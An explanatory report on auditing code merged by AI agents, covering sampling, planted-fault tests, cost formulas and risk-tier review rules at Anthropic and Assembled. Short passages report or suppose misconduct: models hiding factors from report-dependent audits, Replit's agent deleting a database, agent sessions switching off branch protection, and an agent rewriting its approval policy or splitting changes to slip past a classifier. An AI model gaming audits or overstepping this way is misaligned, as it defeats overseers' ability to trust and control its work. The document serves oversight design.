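Shared faults also make the measured rate less precise, just as they weaken a clean record. If the eight faults found in seven days are really two mistakes with four copies each, the margin of error is about twice as wide as the formula gives. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) reports a similar problem in a test of AI code reviewers on eight cases with planted defects. One setup's apparent advantage disappeared after a correction for claims that came from the same case. The engineers should therefore record the number of distinct mistakes as well as the number of faulty merges.

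### Drawing the sample

The list the software samples from has to be complete. The PCAOB points out that auditors can't find missing debts by sampling the debts a company has recorded. They have to sample from something that would include the missing ones, such as later payments. Similarly, if the team samples only merges by accounts labelled as agents, it will miss merges an agent made through a person's account, so it should sample from everything that entered the main branch. Even then, it will miss actions that don't produce a merge, such as the commands Replit's agent used to delete a database.

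Whether anyone reviews a change should not depend on the agent's own account of it. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to report which factors had influenced an answer, under different audit rules. When the models could see the payoff for each possible report, they overwhelmingly hid factors if reporting more of them made an audit more likely, and overwhelmingly told the truth if the chance of an audit didn't depend on the report. They were much less strategic when they had to work out the payoffs themselves, so today's agents may not exploit a report-dependent audit rule unprompted. In a calculation of the best strategy in 600 artificial cases, auditing 10 percent of reports regardless of content was enough to make honesty the best choice in 98.4 percent.

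Wang and colleagues found weak evidence of the same behaviour in training. When they audited only answers with suspicious scores, slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold, though the difference from random audits could have been due to chance. Random audits improved the models about as much per audit as targeted ones did.

The team can also use stratified sampling, which divides the merges into groups and samples each group at its own rate. Suppose 40 of the 400 daily merges touch payment code and 10 percent of those are faulty, while the other 360 have a fault rate of 3.3 percent, which gives the same total of 16 faults. A simple random sample would include about six payment changes a day. If the engineers instead read 30 payment changes and 30 others, they would find two faults a day, up from 1.2, and 1.5 of those would be in payment code, up from 0.3.

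They can't then divide two faults by 60 readings, because payment changes are overrepresented. They have to weight each group by its share of all merges:

$$(0.1 \times 5\%) + (0.9 \times 1.7\%) \approx 2\%.$$

The drawback is a wider margin on the overall rate, about 1.6 points after seven days instead of 1.3, because fewer readings go to the large group. The PCAOB allows auditors to group items this way and to examine some items in full when they can't justify any sampling risk.

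Grouping merges by agent also makes sense because Kraishan found differences between products. A single rate for all agents could stay the same while one agent improved and another got worse.

Finally, a sample no longer represents the whole if readers skip a tedious change, such as a 900-line merge, or replace it with an easier one. Under PCAOB standards, auditors testing a company's controls ordinarily count an item they can't examine as a deviation. The same rule would give engineers a reason to finish reading the change or admit that nobody can review one that large.

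### Finding out what the readers miss

All these calculations depend on the detection rate, which the engineers can't learn by counting the faults they found. They can estimate it by blind re-reading, in which a second engineer reads some of the same changes without seeing the first one's verdict. If the second reader finds 20 faults and the first had found 10 of them, the first reader's detection rate is about one half.

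That estimate is too high if some faults are harder to notice than others. If two readers each notice 90 percent of 50 obvious faults and 10 percent of 50 subtle ones, each finds 50 of the 100 faults, so the true detection rate is 50 percent. But the first reader will also have found 41 of the second reader's 50 faults, so the estimate will be 82 percent.

Adding more readers brings diminishing returns. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) pooled repeated independent AI readings of the same code and counted a fault as found if any reading flagged it. Extra readings found fewer and fewer new faults, but the total never levelled off clearly enough to establish a limit. Pooling also accumulates the false alarms from every reading.

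Planted faults avoid the circularity because whoever planted them knows where they are. The team puts a known fault into a copy of a merged change, slips the copy into the day's readings, and counts how often readers find the fault. The copy must never enter the main branch. The team should also include a few unaltered changes, because otherwise a reader who objects to everything would get a perfect score.

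*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a careful test of an AI reviewer on scientific code written by AI, with 65 planted defects and 69 clean controls. The reviewer rejected 46 of the defective changes, and a check by another model found that it had named the planted defect in 44 of those cases. Most of its objections to the clean controls also identified real weaknesses, so an apparent false alarm in such a test may be a fault nobody knew about.

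A small test gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), AI auditors found 10 of 12 planted defects at the first attempt and accepted all 12 clean versions. Finding 10 of 12 is consistent with a true detection rate from 52 to 98 percent. To estimate a rate near 50 percent to within 10 percentage points, the engineers would need about 100 planted defects. If five of the 60 daily readings each contained one, that would take 20 working days.

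The planted faults should also resemble the ones the team worries about. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of several short functions. Some were textbook errors, such as stopping a loop one step early. Others broke a business convention, such as calculating an insurance refund on a fixed 365-day year when the contract required actual days. AI reviewers' detection rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent across models and types of bug. An average over such different faults would barely help a team decide how far to trust a sample of payment changes in which the audit found no faults.

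Planting faults continuously also helps the team interpret a change in the observed fault rate. Suppose the rate falls from 2 percent to 1 percent. If readers still catch half the planted faults, the agent's code has probably improved. If they now catch only a quarter, the code is as faulty as before and the readers are missing more.

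## Matching the review rule to the risk of the change

Suppose two faulty changes reach the online shop's customers on the same morning. One mislabels a button in the account settings, and an engineer fixes it after lunch. The other charges some customers twice, and the shop spends weeks on refunds. If the ten engineers had time to read only one of these changes before it merged, they would choose the second. Most changes fall between these two, so the team needs a way to compare the delay from reviewing a change before it merges with the harm that review could prevent.

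### When approval before merge pays for itself

We can measure both effort and losses in minutes of engineers' time. Reading a change takes $c$ minutes. Making it wait adds $w$, mostly because its sponsor has to come back to it later and resolve conflicts with newer merges. A share $p$ of changes is faulty, and $s$ is the detection rate. The loss from a fault is $L_0$ if a reader finds it before the merge, $L_a$ if an auditor finds it afterwards, and $L_u$ if users find it first.

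Under review before merge, the team pays for reading and waiting on every change, and users find the faults that the reader missed. A change costs on average

$$c + w + p\,[\,sL_0 + (1-s)L_u\,].$$

Under a sampled audit, nothing waits and the team reads only a share $f$ of its merges. An auditor finds a given fault with probability $fs$, and otherwise users do:

$$fc + p\,[\,fsL_a + (1-fs)L_u\,].$$

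Review before merge is therefore cheaper when

$$c(1-f) + w \;<\; ps\,[\,fL_a + (1-f)L_u - L_0\,].$$

The left side is the extra time it takes, and the right side is the loss it prevents.

Suppose $c = 10$, $w = 20$, $f = 0.08$, $p = 0.04$, $s = 0.5$ and $L_0 = 10$. For a minor interface change, suppose the loss from a fault is 60 minutes if an auditor finds it and 120 if users do. For a change to payments or stored data, suppose the loss is 10,000 or 20,000 minutes, which is about four or eight weeks of one engineer's work. The left side is 29.2 minutes for both changes. The right side is 2.1 minutes for the interface change and about 384 for the payment change, so the audit is better for the interface change and review before merge is better for the payment change.

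| Average cost per change, in minutes | Review before merge | Sampled audit | No human review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Minor interface change | 32.6 | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| Payment or data change | 430 | 785 | 800 |

All these inputs are guesses, but they could be far off without changing either answer. For payment changes, the audit would become cheaper only if the agent's fault rate fell from 4 percent to below 0.3 percent. For interface changes, reviewing first would become cheaper only if the fault rate exceeded 55 percent. Even if waiting cost nothing, the left side would be 9.2, still between 2.1 and 384.

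The difficult cases are in between. If the loss from a fault is always half as large when an auditor finds it as when users do, the two rules break even when $L_u$ is about 1,530 minutes, or 26 hours. A team can therefore ask, for each kind of change, whether the average loss from a fault that reached users would be more than about three days' work. That average has to include rare disasters. If a fault usually wastes an hour but one time in a hundred wipes out data worth 200,000 minutes of work, the average loss is over 2,000 minutes and someone should review the change before it is committed.

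### Dividing up the readings

The formula treats each change separately, but the team can read only 60 of the 400 changes made each day. If 30 of them touch payments or alter data in ways a revert can't undo, and the team reads those before they merge, it can read 30 of the other 370, a sample of about 8 percent. If the team defines the high-risk tier so broadly that it contains 60 changes, it can't sample any of the rest, and if the tier contains more than 60, a queue of changes awaiting review builds up.

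Going by the last column of the table, the team can't justify auditing its low-risk changes by the faults the audit removes. An audit reading of an interface change takes ten minutes and saves 1.2 minutes on average, so the 30 readings take five hours a day and save 36 minutes. To be worth the time, the audit has to show whether the agent's fault rate has changed and whether the changes in the low tier really are low-risk.

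In the high tier, by contrast, the team has good reason to read more. A reviewed payment change still takes 430 minutes on average, because the reader misses half the faults. If a second reader's misses were independent of the first's, ten more minutes of reading would raise detection to 75 percent and save another 200 minutes per change. Giving thirty changes a second reading would use up the time set aside for the sample. Since each second reading would save so much time, the engineers would do better to each find another half hour a day than to give up the sample.

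### The Claude Code team's rule

Anthropic's Claude Code team already sorts its changes by risk. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describes the rule in a post written with two colleagues and published on October 15. Software first runs the tests, and Claude reviews the change for bugs and, separately, for security problems. A classifier, here a program that reads each change and assigns it a risk tier, then determines how many people must approve. @IT, which summarized the post, gives these examples:

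| Tier | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---:|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal-only features, additions behind a feature flag | 0 |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes; sensitive areas such as caching, the automatic updater and the system prompt | 1 |
| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two approvals | 2 |

A second classifier can still flag a low-tier change for human review, and changes to some parts of the code always require it.

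The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. It measures how many human approvals and comments each pull request gets and how long it waits for a person. It also tracks reverts and incidents, because a rise in those would mean the team had only moved human time instead of saving it.

This differs from commit-then-review at Apache, where the core developers had agreed to read what others merged. For low-tier changes, the Claude Code team relies on machine review before the merge. After the merge, it relies on its own staff using the new version first, and on the author and an on-call engineer watching for problems.

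The team moved to this rule gradually. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), published in July, Cat Wu said the process had taken more than six months. At first people reviewed everything. The team then dropped human review for particular files once Claude's review was "catching 100% of the issues there". That result is more reassuring if there were many issues. A reviewer that caught all of 20 known issues could still have a true miss rate as high as 14 percent, and issues that nobody found don't count against it.

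### What the revert figures leave out

Anthropic's main evidence for the rule is that merges more than doubled between June and September, while the share that were reverted fell by over 40 percent. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) points out that nobody has independently checked these figures. Even if they are accurate, they don't show that the tiers caused the improvement.

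The Claude Code team's mix of changes may have shifted, which can lower the revert rate without making any kind of change safer. If a team merges 1,000 changes and reverts 20, its revert rate is 2 percent. If it then merges 1,000 trivial changes and reverts none of them, the rate falls to 1 percent. According to Willison's interview, Claude Tag, an agent that works in the team's Slack channels, was landing 65 percent of the team's product pull requests by July. Users can tell it to watch a channel and propose a fix for every bug report, which probably produces many small changes.

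The models also improved over the same months. Wu called Fable a "step change", and Anthropic released Opus 5 in July. After one pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review and repair overnight, the team changed how Claude re-reviews a pull request after a fix. About 59 percent of the code Claude kept flagging in that overnight case had been there since the first review. With the new rules, the share of internal pull requests that passed after one round rose from 65 to 78 percent, according to @IT.

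Revert rates also miss faults that engineers fix in the code or by switching off a feature flag. When the post appeared, users had only had about two weeks to find faults in changes merged at the end of September, compared with more than three months for changes merged in June. A revert rate gives a wrong label the same weight as lost data. The team tracks incidents as well, but the result Anthropic repeated when it launched the product in November covers only reverts. Reporting reverts, switched-off flags and incidents for each tier would be much more informative.

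Still, if dropping human approval for low-risk changes had caused many obvious failures, the share of changes reverted would probably have risen. The figures are reasonable evidence that this did not happen, but they provide little evidence about rare, serious faults.

### Automatic approval at Assembled

Assembled, which sells customer-support software, introduced a similar rule after its engineers were left waiting for reviews. Its chief technology officer, Wang, reports in *Code review bottlenecks* (2026) that the median time to a first review rose from 3.5 hours in December 2025 to over 16 hours in May 2026. The company first let software approve pull requests that changed only tests, but there were only a handful a week. It then built a broader system in which Codex and Claude Code each review the pull request separately and a third agent applies the company's policy.

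The policy excludes changes to authentication, billing and permissions from automatic approval, along with any change that introduces a new architectural pattern. It also requires a good description and direct evidence that the change works. One fixed rule limits automatic approval to pull requests under 1,000 changed lines, far more than an Apache committer would have called small.

In the three weeks after the full launch, automatic approvals grew to 43 percent of merges. Merges rose to 2.4 times their level before Assembled adopted agents. The share reverted stayed at 0.8 percent, so the number of reverts also rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Customers and staff reported 27 percent fewer bugs per week, though the company considers the period too short to be conclusive.

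People kept reviewing. If the 43 percent and 2.4 figures cover the same weeks, people were approving about 1.4 times as many pull requests as before the agents arrived. Merges of pull requests over 600 lines grew 3.5-fold, although the software generally didn't approve those. Assembled says this happened because reviewers no longer had to handle small, conventional changes all day and could concentrate on the changes that needed them. This fits the idea of reserving limited human review for high-risk changes, but the increase in large merges doesn't show that people reviewed them well.

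The software's reviews cost Assembled about $3.57 per attempt. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* puts the average price of its deeper review at $15 to $25. If an engineer's hour costs $100, Assembled's review costs as much as about two minutes of an engineer's time, and a $20 review costs as much as 12. For a minor interface change, catching half the faults before the merge saves 2.2 minutes on the assumptions above. Even before counting false alarms, the $3.57 review would just about pay for itself and the $20 review would not. For a payment change, both reviews are cheap compared with the faults they could catch.

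Neither company compared review before merge with a sampled audit, and Assembled describes its results as observational. A proper comparison would randomly assign similar changes to the two rules and count the faults that reached users under each. No such trial seems to have been published, though one could easily have gone unnoticed.

The hypothetical team could run a trial to compare the two rules. Under the team's assumed figures, users would encounter a fault in 2 percent of the changes reviewed before merge and in 3.84 percent of the others. Detecting that difference would take about 1,300 changes under each rule, and the engineers would need about 23 working days to do the reading. The trial would be most useful for medium-risk changes, where the formula gives no clear answer and a wrong choice does limited harm.

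### Who decides the tier

Sorting changes by risk protects the shop only if the payment changes are put in the high tier. On the earlier figures, putting a payment change in the low tier by mistake adds 355 minutes on average, while putting an interface change in the high tier adds 27. A classifier should therefore send a change to a person whenever its chance of belonging in the high tier is above about 7 percent, as long as people have time to read it.

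A classifier can look very accurate and still miss many risky changes. If 1 percent of the 370 low-tier changes belong in the high tier, the classifier misplaces nearly four changes a day. If all 30 changes in the high tier belong there, it has missed more than a tenth of the risky ones. At 355 minutes each, the mistakes take up about 22 hours of the team's time a day.

The kind of change is only a rough guide to its risk. In *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*, Danjou (2026) suggests merging dependency updates automatically if they pass tests and security scans, spot-checking refactoring, and closely reviewing changes that alter behaviour, touch shared interfaces or are hard to roll back. This seems a sensible starting point, but a dependency update can change one line of the shop's code and bring in thousands of lines of third-party code, and a seemingly harmless refactoring of the function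 that rounds prices could affect every invoice.

People usually write the rules and a model applies them. At Anthropic, the people responsible for an area of code can decide which of its low-risk changes may merge on automatic checks alone. Claude Ship, launched in November 2026, offers customers something similar. Its approval agent reads a plain-language policy file that the team keeps in the repository. With the right policy and GitHub's automatic merging switched on, a pull request can be merged with no human action. Anthropic warns that the product "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues".

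An agent could influence its own tier by changing that file. Osmani (2026) explains in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* that the product's /ship command won't commit changes to files that set rules, such as instructions for Claude or GitHub settings, so a person has to commit them. But this limits only one command, and sessions like those that switched off branch protection at Bashi AI could also rewrite a policy. The repository itself should therefore require a named person, whose account agents can't use, to approve any change to the policy. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* tells teams to protect their branches by requiring approval from a code owner, someone responsible for that part of the code.

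An agent can also shape a change to fit the policy. Assembled's engineers did this by adding test evidence and breaking large changes into smaller ones that were more likely to qualify. The company mostly wanted this, but it also watched for people gaming the system. An agent might do the same simply because earlier requests were turned down. It could add a new discount calculation in one pull request, before anything uses it, then change a single line in a second to make the checkout use it. Each change looks minor if the classifier considers it separately.

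Feature flags create a similar gap. An addition behind a flag is low-risk while the flag is off, so the Claude Code team can reasonably let it merge without human approval. The risky step is turning the flag on, which may not involve a merge. At Anthropic, turning on a flag stopped about 44 tests. A team that puts flagged code in the low tier should set a separate tier for turning the flag on.

Setting the tier before the agent writes any code can reduce its influence on the tier. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* recommends that Claude first write a plan naming the files it will change, the risks and the tests. An engineer approves routine plans, and a technical lead or architect approves riskier ones. Software could then compare the finished change with the plan and raise the tier if the agent had changed files the plan didn't name. If the classifier can raise a tier but never lower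 one, the agent can't lower the tier by making its change look harmless. The person who approves the plan can still misjudge its risk, especially if nobody has noticed that the checkout depends on the rounding function.

### Auditing the lowest tier

A team can run a classifier alongside its existing reviews before letting it decide anything. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic advises most customers to start its approval agent in an observe-only mode. Assembled's policy team at first reviewed every pull request and compared its own decision with the software's. Because people still review every change, they can spot risky changes the classifier would have let through and safe ones it would have sent to them.

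Once a classifier decides which changes need review, an engineer who has to read a corrected typo will complain that the policy is too strict, but nobody will complain about a payment change that merged unread until it goes wrong. A team that adjusts its policy in response to complaints will therefore gradually make it more lenient. Assembled's early reviews did find its policy far too conservative, and the company may have been right to loosen it. It kept reviewing the quality of approvals, daily at first and then less often, which gave it a chance to notice if it had loosened the policy too much.

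Whoever reads the hypothetical team's random sample of 30 low-tier merges a day should therefore record whether each change was in the right tier as well as whether it was faulty. The tier is usually easier to judge, since a reader can often see that a change affects payments without knowing whether the calculation is correct. If 1 percent of low-tier merges are misplaced and readers always recognise them, the first one should appear in the sample after about three working days. If only one in 1,000 is misplaced, it should take about 33. If readers find none in 20 working days, the true rate is probably below 0.5 percent, which could still mean nearly two misplaced changes a day across all low-tier merges.

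A single misclassified change can reveal a gap in the policy. If an auditor finds that the classifier treated the rounding function as harmless, the engineers can add the function to the list of code that always needs human review, then search earlier merges for other changes to it. They can also run the classifier on past changes that caused incidents to see which it would have let through. The Claude Code team already tests its AI reviewer on reverted changes and those that caused incidents.

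The team should also decide in advance when to stop trusting the classifier. The Claude Code team does not yet have an automatic way to tighten approvals when reverts or incidents rise. According to @IT, its engineers want one before they allow more merges without a person. If auditors find two misplaced changes in a week, the hypothetical team could start requiring a person's approval for every change the classifier is unsure about. If one low-tier merge in 1,000 is misplaced, chance alone would trigger this rule in about 1 percent of weeks. If the misplacement rate rose to 2 percent, the team would have about an 80 percent chance of noticing within the first week.
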